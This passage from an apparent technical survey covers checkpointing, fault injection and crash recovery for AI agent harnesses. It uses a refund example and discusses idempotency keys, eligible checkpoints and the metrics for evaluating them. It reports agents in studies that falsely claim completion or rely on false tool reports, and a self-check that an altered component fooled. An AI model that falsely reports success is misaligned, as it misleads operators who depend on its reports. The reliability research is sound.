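Young/Daly and its version for agents both assume that the failure rate stays the same throughout a run. Ord (2025) argued in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that this is roughly true of the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons. On this view, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where the task's length is the time a person would need to do it. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of all two-hour tasks. Ord suggested that this happens because long tasks consist of many subtasks, failing any one of them fails the whole task, and agents recover poorly from mistakes.

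Under the theory, tasks that an agent completes 80% of the time should be ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 0.32, times as long as tasks it completes half the time. METR had measured these lengths for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord thought this was close enough, given the noise in the data.

By February 2026 Ord had changed his mind, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* he accepted a new analysis as evidence against a constant failure rate. The analysis fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, whose extra parameter lets the failure rate rise or fall with time, and the fitted rate fell for every model. If the rate does fall, a harness should check more often near the start of a run than near the end.

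A falling curve may have a different cause, though. If an agent's chance of success halved with every 10 minutes of task length for half of all tasks, and with every 100 minutes for the other half, average success would fall by 28% over the first 10 minutes but by only 7% between 100 and 110 minutes. The failure rate would seem to decline, although it is constant for each kind of task, because the longer tasks that the agent still completed would mostly be the easier kind. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that curves of the kind fitted to METR's data cannot rule out a rate that rises during a task, however good the measurements are.

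Zhao instead compares repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant, two runs of a task both succeed as often as one run of a task twice as long, even if some tasks are much harder than others. Both runs succeed more often than that if the rate rises during a task, and less often if it falls. None of the models in METR's data showed a clearly falling rate. In the older of two data releases, all five of the strongest models showed a rising rate when Zhao paired runs from different batches. In the newer release, three of five did. But when Zhao used only the newer release's tasks with lengths based on timed human attempts, none of ten strong models showed a clear rise.

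These results depend on further assumptions, including that repeated runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. A rising rate could also just mean that a task's difficulty grows faster than the time a person needs for it. METR's data can't be used to test this, because no task in it appears at two lengths.

A constant error rate is therefore a sensible first guess for setting a check interval, but the evidence doesn't establish it, and anyone running agents should replace the guess with error rates from their own runs. METR's data also can't be used to estimate *M* in the Young/Daly formula, because *M* depends on how often servers and containers crash.

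### Saving while the agent waits for the model

A harness can also save without a fixed interval. *Belayer* (Zhou, Hu et al., 2026) describes a system for training agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks in sandboxes and learns from its scores. After each step, Belayer compares the expected redo time with the expected save delay. The expected redo time is the time needed to repeat all the work since the last checkpoint, multiplied by the chance of a failure in the next step. The expected save delay is only the part of the save that is likely to outlast the model's current reply, because the sandbox is idle until that reply arrives. Belayer saves when the expected redo time is at least as long as the expected save delay, unless the system is busy.

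For example, if 300 seconds of work are unprotected and the next step has a 1% chance of failing, the expected time spent redoing work is 3 seconds. A 5-second save is worthwhile if the model will probably take another 10 seconds to reply, because the save will finish before the reply arrives. If the reply is due in one second, the save would delay the run by about 4 seconds, which is more than the expected 3 seconds of rework, so Belayer postpones the save.

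The rule accounts only for the next step, although a save also protects the work during later steps, so it can result in saving too rarely. In the earlier case of a 20-second save and a crash every 10 hours, with one-minute steps, Belayer's rule would wait until 200 minutes of work were at risk if none of the save overlapped with a model reply. That is ten times the Young/Daly interval. The rule works better when most saves can happen during replies.

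Zhou, Hu and colleagues compared it with two fixed schedules, using 128 task attempts and a 1% chance of failure at each step. The last column gives the increase over a run with no failures and no saves.

| Storage | When it saves | Number of saves | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disk | After every step | 1,143 | 276.7% |
| Hard disk | After every third step | 243 | 44.4% |
| Hard disk | Belayer's rule | 46 | 21.6% |
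| Solid-state drive | After every step | 674 | 12.5% |
| Solid-state drive | After every third step | 209 | 6.3% |
| Solid-state drive | Belayer's rule | 179 | 2.1% |

The adaptive rule was fastest on both kinds of storage, and it saved far less often when saving was slow. Hiding the time spent saving explains only part of its speed advantage. On the solid-state drive, Belayer's saves delayed the run by 14.0 seconds in total, compared with 9.7 seconds for saving after every third step, so the rest of the gain presumably came from having less work to redo.

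Belayer also requires the context and the environment in a checkpoint to come from the same point between two actions. It freezes the sandbox, saves its files and running processes, and links them to the matching conversation. Like Inspect, it never uses an incomplete checkpoint. After a failure, Belayer builds a fresh sandbox from the checkpoint, and the model chooses its next actions anew. Otherwise, a failure can mislead the model. In one example from Zhou, Hu and colleagues, an artificial out-of-memory error appeared in the conversation as an ordinary tool result. The model mistook it for a fault in the program it was supposed to repair, and the real bug stayed hidden.

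Belayer's recovery tests stopped sandboxes at random moments during scripted sequences of actions. All 593 interrupted runs ended with the same files and process state as an uninterrupted run. Belayer restored a checkpoint in 530 of them and started over in the other 63 because no checkpoint was ready. This is good evidence that the mechanism works, but it comes from only three sequences of six actions, with no model choosing what to do. Like Crab and DeltaBox, Belayer restores only the sandbox, and it blocks actions that would change anything outside. Restoring the sandbox is enough for many coding tasks.

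### The newest checkpoint may be the wrong one

Belayer restores the newest complete checkpoint, but a complete checkpoint can still hold work that should not be reused. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of an agent editing a document. The agent saves version A, which passes its checks, then tries some changes and saves them as version B, which fails a check. When a tool call later fails, B is the newest checkpoint, but A is the newest eligible one, meaning the current evidence and rules allow the agent to continue from it. Eligibility can change if an approval expires or the facts behind it change.

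Zhang and Liu set out a contract under which a recovery system needs permission for each combination of saved state and action. In the refund run, the checkpoint after refund 16 may be sound, and looking up refund 17 from there is safe, but resending the request without an idempotency key is not. If no combination is permitted, the system should stop or hand the task to a person. A test of the contract must therefore include both cases where stopping is right and cases where it is wrong, because otherwise a system that always stopped would get a perfect score.

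The contract also requires the harness to carry out its decision, keep the evidence for it and limit repeated attempts. Zhang and Liu's first test system allows three recoveries and stores its count of actions outside the restored state, so the count survives a rollback, unlike Inspect's counters.

Their file challenges show why the choice of checkpoint needs its own test. In four scripted cases, the system saved an eligible version A and then an ineligible version B before a failure. Restoring the newest checkpoint brought back B every time, while restoring the newest eligible checkpoint brought back A. Both rules restored the selected version exactly and all the final results passed, so those checks did not detect that B was ineligible.

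Zhang and Liu then repeated the comparison with 20 pairs of runs on real files. In each run, a model rewrote an approved document and, as instructed, left out a required element such as a heading or a citation. After a simulated timeout, all 20 runs using the newest-checkpoint rule restored the faulty version, while all 20 using the eligibility rule restored the approved one. Even so, all 40 final files passed after a separate model call to repair them.

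The 20–0 split follows from the design, since a rule that always takes the newest version will take a faulty one whenever the faulty one is newest. It doesn't estimate how often this happens in practice. The challenges show that a tester who looks only at the restored bytes and the final file will miss that the agent resumed from a forbidden version. That could matter a great deal if the agent had emailed customers from the faulty version before repairing it. The challenges don't show that eligibility rules lead to better documents, and they used short documents, checks for exact pieces of text and a single kind of failure.

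In a separate experiment, Zhang and Liu tested whether the system continued after a failure only if it had permission at the moment of failure. They built six groups of three cases. In the first case of each group, the evidence was current and the system had to continue. In the second, all the evidence had expired, so no checkpoint was eligible. In the third, a checkpoint was eligible, but an unresolved external effect ruled out every way of continuing. Each case was run twice, and the system correctly continued in all 12 runs of the first case and refused in all 24 runs of the other two. Because the researchers supplied the rules and the facts, these results show only that the system followed its policy. The experiment did not test whether a harness could work out a good policy for itself.

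The same experiment exposed a weakness in how a harness might check its own recovery. Zhang and Liu replaced one component with a version that permitted another kind of action. The checker accepted the run when it read the policy from that component, because the altered behaviour matched the altered policy. When it used a copy of the policy saved before the component started, it rejected the run, but the action had already taken effect and the rejection did not undo it.

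## How to turn an injected failure into a measurement

Engineers injected faults into computers long before AI agents existed, because natural failures are too rare to study. *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) describes such a test by four sets: the faults, the work the system is doing when they occur, the readouts collected, and the measures computed from those readouts. The measures estimate how often a system handles a fault once it has occurred.

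Netflix later took the practice into live services. Its Chaos Monkey shuts down randomly chosen virtual machines during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes the method behind it. The tester picks an output that shows whether the service is healthy, such as the number of videos started per second, which Netflix uses. The tester then injects a fault for one group of users, leaves a control group alone, and looks for a difference in that output between the two groups.

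A control group works well for agent experiments too. Running experiments in production, as Netflix prefers, is unsuitable at least for refunds, because it could pay real customers twice. A single health metric is also too coarse, since the number of completed refund runs would look normal even while the agent issued duplicate refunds.

### The parts of a test

A tester first has to specify the fault and the exact point where it occurs. "A timeout at refund 17" is too vague, because resending the request is safe if the injector blocked it but risky if the injector dropped only the reply.

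The tester then needs proof that the fault fired. *ChaosLLM* (Iannillo) tested three OpenAI models on five small tasks and made a tool hang forever in some of the runs. Of the 45 runs with a hang, 15 still ended with the right answer, but in all 15 the agent had never called the blocked tool. Those runs show that the agent could do without the tool, but they don't show recovery from a hang. The proof should come from the injector's own record. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that 1,189 of 1,191 planned faults had taken effect. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026), a study of ten kinds of fault in tool actions, lacked such a record for 500 trials on each of two platforms, so it had to mark them as unknown and run a separate supplement.

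Each fault run needs a matched control run, with the same task, starting state, model, harness and budget but no fault. He et al. also injected faults only into tasks that the same agent had first solved without one. This excludes tasks the agent can't solve, but the agent can still fail a task it has solved once, even without a fault, so the control run is still needed.

Finally, the test needs an independent oracle. For refunds, this could be the payment service's test ledger together with the mail server's log. The harness's event log isn't suitable, because it has the gap that the test is meant to examine.

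An oracle can also be wrong. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) audits τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks that compares the agent's final database with the one a reference solution produces. The scoring function resets the database, runs the reference solution, and leaves the result in place. This doesn't affect the benchmark's own runner, but Chen's harness scored each run again after the session had ended, so it graded the reference solution instead of the agent's work. The measured success rate over 4,320 runs was 94.3%. Replaying the agents' actions on a clean database gave 65.5% and changed which agent ranked first.

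Simple checks can catch such defects. In Chen's suite, a run that does nothing must fail, the reference solution must pass, and scoring a run twice must give the same verdict and leave the database unchanged.

### The measures

With these parts in place, the tester can compute four measures. *G* is the goal, *I* is the conditions that must always hold, *A* is the permitted actions and *B* is the budget.

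- State reconstruction = facts the resumed agent states correctly ÷ all facts in the oracle's record. False beliefs = facts it states wrongly ÷ the same total.
- Unsafe action after failure = share of fault runs with an unsafe action after the injection point − share of control runs with one after the same point.
- Verified success = runs that meet *G* by the oracle's record and stay within *I*, *A* and *B* ÷ all runs.
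- False completion = runs reported complete that the oracle shows are not ÷ all runs reported complete.

False beliefs need their own count because wrong answers are more dangerous than missing ones. An agent that lists refund 17 as "unpaid" will probably pay it again, yet it gets the same score for correct facts as an agent that lists the refund as "unknown". The second measure includes a subtraction because agents also break rules when nothing has failed.

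The last two measures have different denominators, and a tester should report both. An agent that hands every task to a person has no false completions, but its verified success is zero.

Some runs stay unresolved because the oracle's record is missing or unclear. Counting them as failures can distort a result badly. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examined a set of τ-bench runs in which the benchmark graded only runs that ended in an expected way and recorded the rest as zeros. Grading every run raised one agent's accuracy on 41 tasks from 0.30 to 0.43. It is safer to report a range, as in an audit by Gao and Zhou that Chen describes. With *P* passes and *U* unresolved runs out of *N*, the success rate lies between *P*/*N* and (*P* + *U*)/*N*.

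It is also a mistake to average the four measures into one score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still average well. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its overall reliability score for this reason.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester prepares 100 different batches of 40 refunds and runs each batch twice against a test payment service that doesn't support idempotency keys. The control run has no crash. In the fault run, the injector kills the harness after the service has paid refund 17 but before the reply arrives, and a new harness then resumes from the event log. The tester confirms from the injector's record that all 100 faults fired. The numbers in this example are invented.

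| Outcome | Fault runs | Control runs |
|---|---|---|
| Reported complete, and verified | 72 | 95 |
| Reported complete, but one customer paid twice | 20 | 1 |
| Reported complete, but a confirmation email missing | 2 | 2 |
| Reported complete, but the oracle's record is lost | 2 | 0 |
| Refund 17 handed to a person | 4 | 0 |
| Out of budget | 0 | 2 |

Counting completion reports would miss the customers who were paid twice. The reported completion rate is 96% with the crash and 98% without it, so a tester who relied on it would conclude that the crash hardly matters. Checking that every customer had received a refund would miss the double payments too, because customers who were paid twice also pass that check.

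The problem is visible in the other measures. Verified success is 95% without the crash and 72% to 74% with it, depending on whether the two unresolved runs succeeded. At least 22 of 96 completion reports (23%) are false with the crash, compared with 3 of 98 (3%) without it. The crash raises the share of runs with an unsafe action by 19 percentage points, or by 21 if both unresolved runs contain one. The four hand-overs lower verified success, but they do not count as unsafe actions or false completions.

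Rabanser and colleagues measure fault robustness as accuracy with faults divided by accuracy without them, capped at 1. Here, that ratio is 72/95, or 0.76. If the tester had measured accuracy by completion reports, the ratio would have been 0.98.

To measure state reconstruction, the tester asks a copy of each resumed agent for the status of all 40 refunds before the agent acts. The tester uses a copy because the question might prompt the real agent to check. Suppose 100 agents are all right about 39 of the refunds, but for refund 17, which was paid, 5 say "paid", 70 say "unknown" and 25 say "unpaid". Overall, 3,905 of the 4,000 answers are correct (97.6%), and only 0.6% are false beliefs. But a quarter of the agents hold a false belief about refund 17, the only refund the crash affected, so the tester should report the affected facts separately. "Unknown" is also the best answer the log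 can support at that moment, so the five agents that said "paid" were correct only by luck.

The 19 points apply only to runs in which this crash occurs, as Arlat and colleagues' method requires. If this crash occurs in one run out of 1,000, it causes an extra double payment in roughly one run out of 5,300.

### Rare events and repeated runs

Suppose the shop switches to a payment service that accepts idempotency keys, and the tester then sees no double payments in 200 independent fault runs. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is π, the chance of seeing none in 200 runs is (1 − π)²⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% and solving for π gives an upper 95% bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/200), or about 1.5%. Carter and Woolson (2004) derive the general form, 1 − α^(1/*n*), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*. They apply it to small medical trials, where it is easy to assume that a treatment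 with no observed side effects is harmless.

Getting the bound below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a double payment. If failures must be rarer still, testing alone is impractical, and the shop also needs a reason to trust the design, such as a payment service that reliably detects repeated keys.

The calculation assumes independent runs. If the 200 runs are ten repeats of 20 batches, and repeats of a batch always end the same way, the tester has only 20 independent cases and the bound rises to about 14%. Real repeats usually agree only partly, so the runs provide as much evidence as somewhere between 20 and 200 independent cases. Xu's 7,513 trials on each platform reuse 24 constructed cases, and Xu warns against treating the tiny p-values as evidence from hundreds of independent cases.

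*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports that the standard error on a reading test with several questions about each passage tripled once the calculation allowed for related questions. The test was therefore about as precise as one with a ninth as many unrelated questions.

Repeats do reduce the randomness within each task. If *n* tasks each get *K* runs, the variance of the average score is

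(*V* + *W*/*K*)/*n*,

where *V* is the variation between tasks and *W* is the average variation between runs of the same task. More repeats shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, where tasks range evenly from impossible to certain, a second run of each task cuts the variance by a third, but even unlimited repeats cut it by no more than two thirds. Tripling the number of tasks achieves the same reduction, so new tasks are usually the better use of a budget.

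Miller also recommends comparing results task by task, because some batches are harder than others with or without a fault. In the worked example, suppose that the batch with a double payment in its control run also had one in its fault run, and that the unresolved runs count as safe. The difference of 19 points then has a 95% interval of about 11 to 27 points. With 100 pairs, the tester can be confident that the crash causes double payments but has only a rough idea of how many.

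### Frozen replies or a live agent

A tester can run these experiments with recorded model replies or with a live model. Xu captured 96 replies before the fault runs and fed the same ones to every version of the harness, so the model could not cause any difference between versions. This design suits tests of logs, idempotency keys and reconciliation. But recorded replies don't change in response to a fault, so the design can't show what a resumed agent would treat as true or whether it would falsely report success. Compared with replay, a live model in the Crab experiments rescued some damaged runs and made others worse.

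With a live agent, the tester cannot control what the agent sees after the fault. In one of He and colleagues' tests, built on τ-bench, an airline tool reported that it had changed a booking when it had not. An agent could discover the error by reading the booking again. GPT-5.6 Luna had seen the unchanged booking before relying on the tool's report in all 29 of its runs, while DeepSeek V4 Pro never saw it in 30 runs.

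Across five models, the agent relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. It had already seen the contradicting record in only 17 of those 101 runs, saw it afterwards in 27, and never saw it in 57. The 101 runs show that a false report often spreads into later actions or messages, but only the 17 can support a claim that agents disregard evidence in front of them. The tester therefore has to record what the agent saw and when. Small details of the interface also affect what the agent checks. When He and colleagues removed a cue to reread the booking, rereading fell from 61 to 18 of 115 runs.

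The two designs work well together. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) compares recovery methods on identical fault schedules, then tests on a smaller scale with a live model whether the chosen mechanism still works. *AgentCheck* (2026) presents a tool that replays the same fault on a developer's own agent after a fix. A tester with good checkpoints can also start the fault run and the control run from the same state, saved just before refund 17, so both agents have the same history when the fault occurs.

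### ReliabilityBench

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) estimates a surface *R*(*k*, ε, λ), the probability that an agent succeeds in all *k* runs of a task when the tester varies the wording of the instructions to degree ε and injects faults at intensity λ. Small values of ε mean changes such as synonyms and new date formats, and larger values add irrelevant details and mid-task corrections.

Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Each model ran in two kinds of agent: ReAct, which alternates reasoning with actions, and Reflexion, which adds self-criticism after failures. Two runs per setting, across three levels of wording and two levels of faults, made 480 runs per model. Another 320 runs compared types of fault. The higher fault level, λ = 0.2, affected 17.5% of tool calls through a mix of timeouts, rate limits,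 and incomplete, outdated or reformatted data.

Changing the wording lowered Gemini's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%. Faults lowered it by 7.5 points for ReAct and 10 points for Reflexion. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 explicit errors, and Reflexion from 35 of 52. Gupta concludes that simpler agents cope better under stress. The results offer some support for this, but the difference in recovery rates could be due to chance.

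The ranking of fault types is even weaker. Gupta presents rate limits as the most damaging fault, with 93.75% success when they were the only fault, compared with 98.75% for timeouts alone. Each type had 80 runs, so the difference is five failures against one, and the runs reuse the same 20 tasks. The surface is based on six combinations of wording and faults, all at *k* = 2, and both models are several generations old.

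A more serious limitation for a payment agent is how the benchmark injects timeouts. For faults that a retry can fix, the injector returns an error without running the tool. An order that times out was therefore never placed, so the agent can always resend it safely. The benchmark never tests the case where the order goes through but the reply is lost.

ReliabilityBench's goal checks could miss a duplicate anyway. In one travel task, the check tests whether Bob has a confirmed seat on the cheapest flight, so a second booking on a more expensive flight would pass. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) says that ReliabilityBench doesn't compare fabricated claims with the truth, so it can't measure false completion either.

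Rabanser and colleagues tested fault robustness more widely, with 15 models, five runs per task and a fault probability of 0.2. The faults included timeouts and malformed responses. Most models scored close to the maximum, although they still differed clearly in how well they handled reworded instructions. The high scores are good evidence that current agents can work around simple tool errors. However, the measure compares only accuracy, so an agent could reach the maximum while taking more unsafe actions.

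## Crashes and lost replies: repeated, missing and unresolved actions

ReliabilityBench's timeouts don't include the failure at refund 17, where the money may be sent but no reply comes back. Xu injected that failure and nine others, and separately measured whether an action happened twice and whether the harness could detect that it had happened at all.

### Ten faults and seven versions of a harness

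Xu's harness sends actions to a small test service with three operations. It can add an alert to a list, create or update a support ticket, or move a case to a new status, provided the case still has the expected old one. The service keeps its own record of every action that takes effect, which acts as the independent oracle. The ten faults strike at different points:

- before the action takes effect: an invalid permission, a crash just after the harness reserves the action, or a crash just after it marks the action as in progress;
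- after the action takes effect: a lost or delayed reply, a crash before the harness records completion, an error in writing the completion record, or an error in saving the evidence;
- at other moments: a pause or forced stop, a second delivery of the same request, or tampering with the saved evidence.

The full version of the harness blocks actions that lack a valid permission. It records each intention and completion in a ledger, a durable log, and attaches an idempotency key that the service honours. After a restart it queries the service about unfinished actions, and it seals its evidence so that later changes can be detected. Xu compared it with three simpler versions, which have no ledger, keys or reconciliation, and with three that each lack one of its parts. The study ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux, 4,000 of them without faults. All 44 planned comparisons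 gave the same counts on both systems, as expected, because both ran the same code on the same 96 recorded model replies.

| Outcome | Full version | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| An action without valid permission took effect | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 with no protections |
| An action took effect more than once after a crash or second delivery | 0 of 200 | 117 of 200 in each simpler version |
| An action took effect but the ledger shows no completion | 0 of 170 | 170 of 170 without the ledger |
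| A restart failed to reach the correct end state | 0 of 300 | 100 of 300 without the ledger |
| After a crash, the harness could not tell whether the action had taken effect | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 without reconciliation |
| The harness missed tampering with its evidence | 0 of 89 | 89 of 89 without sealing |

The 170 of 170 result is almost true by definition, because a harness without a ledger has nowhere to record a completion. The difference in restarts is more informative, but Xu removed four related functions together, so it doesn't show which of them mattered.

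### Preventing a duplicate and knowing what happened

The version without reconciliation kept both the ledger and the key. It never repeated an action in the 200 crash and second-delivery trials, although the experiment doesn't show how much each safeguard contributed. But in all 100 trials where the crash came after the action took effect, the harness could not confirm that the action had happened.

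Refund 17 shows why repeated, missing and unresolved actions are separate problems. Suppose the payment service pays only once for requests with the key refund-request-17, but the harness crashes while waiting for the reply. On restart, the harness finds a record of the intended refund but no result. If the refund went through, the customer should get a confirmation and the refund should be ticked off in the progress file. If the request got lost, the customer is still owed £38.50. An agent that assumes success may confirm a payment that was never made, and one that gives up may leave a paid customer without a confirmation.

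The harness can look the refund up, or it can resend the request with the same key and read the answer. Xu's harness does not resend unfinished actions, so the experiment covers only the lookup. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* proves that resending under the same key until a reply arrives is sufficient, provided the service acts on each key at most once and answers repeats with the original result. But services may discard keys after a while. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a proposed design for business tools, returns the stored result of a repeated call for only 24 hours by default, so an agent that crashed on Friday and resumed on Monday would need a lookup.

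Xu's supplementary trials of lost and delayed replies were designed after the first results were known. Each simpler version repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials, while the full version never did. In the other 34 trials, the action was a change of case status, and the service rejected the second request because the case no longer had its old status. A payment service could similarly protect the shop by refunding an order only if it has no refund yet. Without reconciliation, every observed outcome was again unresolved, while the full version resolved them all.

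### What the protections cost

In trials without faults, the full version completed about 3 actions per second on Windows and 42 on Linux, roughly a seventh of the rate with no protections. Refusing invalid permissions had no measurable effect on the rate, but storing permissions and logs durably about halved it. On Windows, the median action took about 91 milliseconds longer than without protections, and the slowest 5% took at least 1.3 seconds longer. These delays would matter in a busy payment system, but much less for an agent that waits several seconds for each model reply. The Windows machine wrote to an external USB drive, which may have made it unusually slow.

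Requiring evidence also reduces availability. The full version saves its evidence after sending the action and won't mark the action complete without it. When Xu made the saving fail, 75 of 100 trials ended unresolved. In the refund run, a full disk could therefore leave refunded customers without confirmations until someone intervened. A harness that continued without the evidence would finish more work but leave gaps in its record, so the shop should decide in advance which behavior it prefers.

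Xu built both the harness and the service, and the experiment assumes that the service handles keys and lookups as specified. The results show that the mechanisms serve different purposes, but not how well they would work with a service whose lookups are slow or incomplete.

### Checking before resending

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* tests reconciliation with a live model and less dependable lookups. After an unclear error, a wrapper around each tool waits, then checks whether the intended result exists. It resends the call at most once, with an idempotency key, and only if the check finds the result missing. The comparison agent resends the call immediately after the error.

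Both agents used Google's Gemini Flash-Lite on two tasks. One was to create a customer record, activate it and send a single welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. At the high fault level, the simulator's fault probabilities were 35% for a timeout after sending, 25% for a delay before a change became visible, 15% for a partly completed action and 10% for a conflict with another change. At the low level, they were between 2% and 5%. Each combination of task, fault level and method had 25 runs, for a total of 300.

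| Task | Fault level | Runs with duplicates: resend at once | Runs with duplicates: check first | Task success: resend at once | Task success: check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Low | 20% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Customer | Medium | 44% | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Customer | High | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Invoice | Low | 32% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Invoice | Medium | 52% | 16% | 96% | 96% |
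| Invoice | High | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

Checking first clearly reduced duplicates, but the comparison overstates its advantage. The other agent had instructions to resend without checking and to leave out keys, so its results don't show what the model would have done by default. The success rates can also hide duplicates. In the customer task, checking first scored 100% at the high fault level although a fifth of the runs contained a duplicate, because the success formula covers the customer's status and activation time, not the number of welcome messages.

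A separate test on the customer task compared three methods at the medium fault level. Resending immediately succeeded in about 58% of runs and produced duplicates in 42%. Checking and never resending succeeded in 80% and produced duplicates in 20%, while checking and then resending if necessary succeeded in 72% and produced duplicates in 28%. The last two results are too close to rank, but the check appears to account for most of the improvement over resending immediately.

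### When the check is out of date

A lookup can miss a completed action if the service updates its search results late. It will also miss a request that has not taken effect yet. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* measured both problems in LIMBO, a set of six simulated services, over 25,930 runs with nine models. When only the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they looked for the completed action before resending. When the original request was still on its way, the same models duplicated the action in 56% of runs, ranging from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7.

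All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending the request still created a duplicate. Almost all of them were using services with a documented lookup delay, and they waited for the length of that delay after the error. But the delay starts when the action takes effect, which in these runs was 90 seconds after the agent sent the request.

Without a key, no amount of checking can guarantee that a request takes effect exactly once. Suppose a request times out and will either never take effect or take effect after a delay δ. An agent that always finishes the task must resend in the first case, within some time *T*. Until the original request takes effect, every lookup gives the same answer in both cases, so the agent behaves the same way in both. If δ is longer than *T*, the agent resends before the original takes effect, and both requests take effect.

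The argument fails if the service guarantees a maximum delay, because the agent can then wait until the maximum has passed. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds before checking raised the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once from 39% to 99%. With delays between 40 seconds and two hours, even a one-hour wait reached only 84%, and the average run took 50 minutes. When every service accepted keys, agents reached 92% in under a minute. The figures depend on the invented spread of delays, but any fixed wait will fail for requests that take longer.

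An unreliable lookup can be worse than none. The duplicate rate was 13% for actions the agent could not look up and 28% to 31% for actions it could. Without a lookup, agents usually asked the human operator, who in the simulation always knew the answer and replied within 15 minutes. A real shop might not have anyone that well informed available overnight.

Client libraries can also create duplicates, because many of them resend failed requests automatically. When *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* simulated this, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because the library resent requests before the model had seen any error. A harness should therefore turn off automatic resending for requests that have external effects and no idempotency key.

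### A key for the action, not for its wording

As Wang and colleagues objected, a key computed from the text of a request no longer matches if the model rewords the request. The keys in both experiments on recovery methods have this weakness. Xu's key depends partly on the content of the request, but the recorded model replies never changed, so the experiment could not reveal a mismatch. The key in *Verified Tool Calls* depends on the content and the approximate time, so a harness that recomputed it after a long outage would get a different key even for identical text.

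*Agent-First Tool API* computes the key from selected input fields only. The key stays the same if the model rewords a comment, but not if it changes a selected field. A key computed from the customer and the amount can also block a legitimate second refund of the same amount.

Agents in LIMBO rarely changed keys. When every service accepted keys, 432 resent requests carried the original key and none caused a duplicate. Two carried a new key, for instance because the model had added "retry1" to the old one, and both caused duplicates. A more common mistake was sending the first request without a key. This happened in 56 cases, 68% of which led to duplicates. A key on the second request cannot protect a first request that had none, as the tool rules in Liu and colleagues' benchmark state. The agents in LIMBO still had the original request in their context, but an agent that resumes from a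 summary may have lost both the wording and the key, so changed keys could be more common after a crash.

The harness can prevent this by reusing the key it stored with the intention, refund-request-17, instead of any key the model supplies later. Ideally, it also resends the stored request rather than the model's new version. If it sends the new version and the model has changed £38.50 to £38.05, a payment service that follows Stripe's rules rejects the request because the key is the same but the details differ. The shop then gets an error to investigate instead of issuing a second refund.

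The harness still has to recognise that the model's new call repeats the old action. This is easy if the refund tool requires the shop's refund-request number, although the model could supply the wrong number. It is harder for an action with no existing identifier, such as a social media post. The second of two similar posts might be a retry or a separate announcement, and no rule for computing keys can distinguish the two cases. The harness could require the model to indicate whether it is retrying, or give each planned post a number before the agent starts sending.

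Keys also guard against duplicates when a network delivers one request twice. The agent sees an ordinary success, so it has no reason to check. In LIMBO, these double deliveries caused duplicates in 74% of runs under the services' normal rules and in 7% when every service accepted keys.

All of this depends on the service. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined 98,291 tools available through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. The protocol lets a tool's provider mark it as safe to repeat, but the mark is only a hint and supplies no key, so a harness has to account for each tool's rules separately. A tool can still accept keys as one of its ordinary inputs, so the survey doesn't show how many do.

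### Cancelling what has already happened

Keys and lookups settle whether an action took place, but they don't help when every outcome is known and the task as a whole cannot finish. Suppose an agent books a flight and a hotel, then finds no rental car, and the trip is pointless without one. Both bookings succeeded, but the agent now needs to cancel them. Undoing completed actions in this way is called compensation. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) found it in none of the coding-agent harnesses surveyed.

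*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts a database method from 1987 called a saga. Each step *T*ᵢ has a compensating step *C*ᵢ, such as a cancellation for a booking. If step *T*ⱼ fails, the system runs *C*ⱼ₋₁, …, *C*₁, undoing the most recent step first because later steps may depend on earlier ones. SagaLLM also saves the inputs, results and dependencies of each step, so that a cancellation has the right booking number. Chang and Geng's evidence consists of worked planning problems, such as rerouting wedding guests around a traffic accident, and they don't report how often cancellations succeed.

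In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) compared SagaLLM with their own system, RAC, which keeps compensation (undoing completed actions) out of the model's plan. RAC logs every tool call. After an error, it retries if the problem looks temporary, then asks a model for an alternative tool. If both fail, it works backwards through the log and cancels everything. In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, and the third booking always failed, so the correct result was to cancel the first two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs, SagaLLM in one, and an ordinary agent in none, even with instructions on how to recover. When they switched from Gemini 2.5 Flash to GPT-5.4, all of the systems failed all three runs. The ranking is weak evidence because the samples are tiny and Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code to run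 it.

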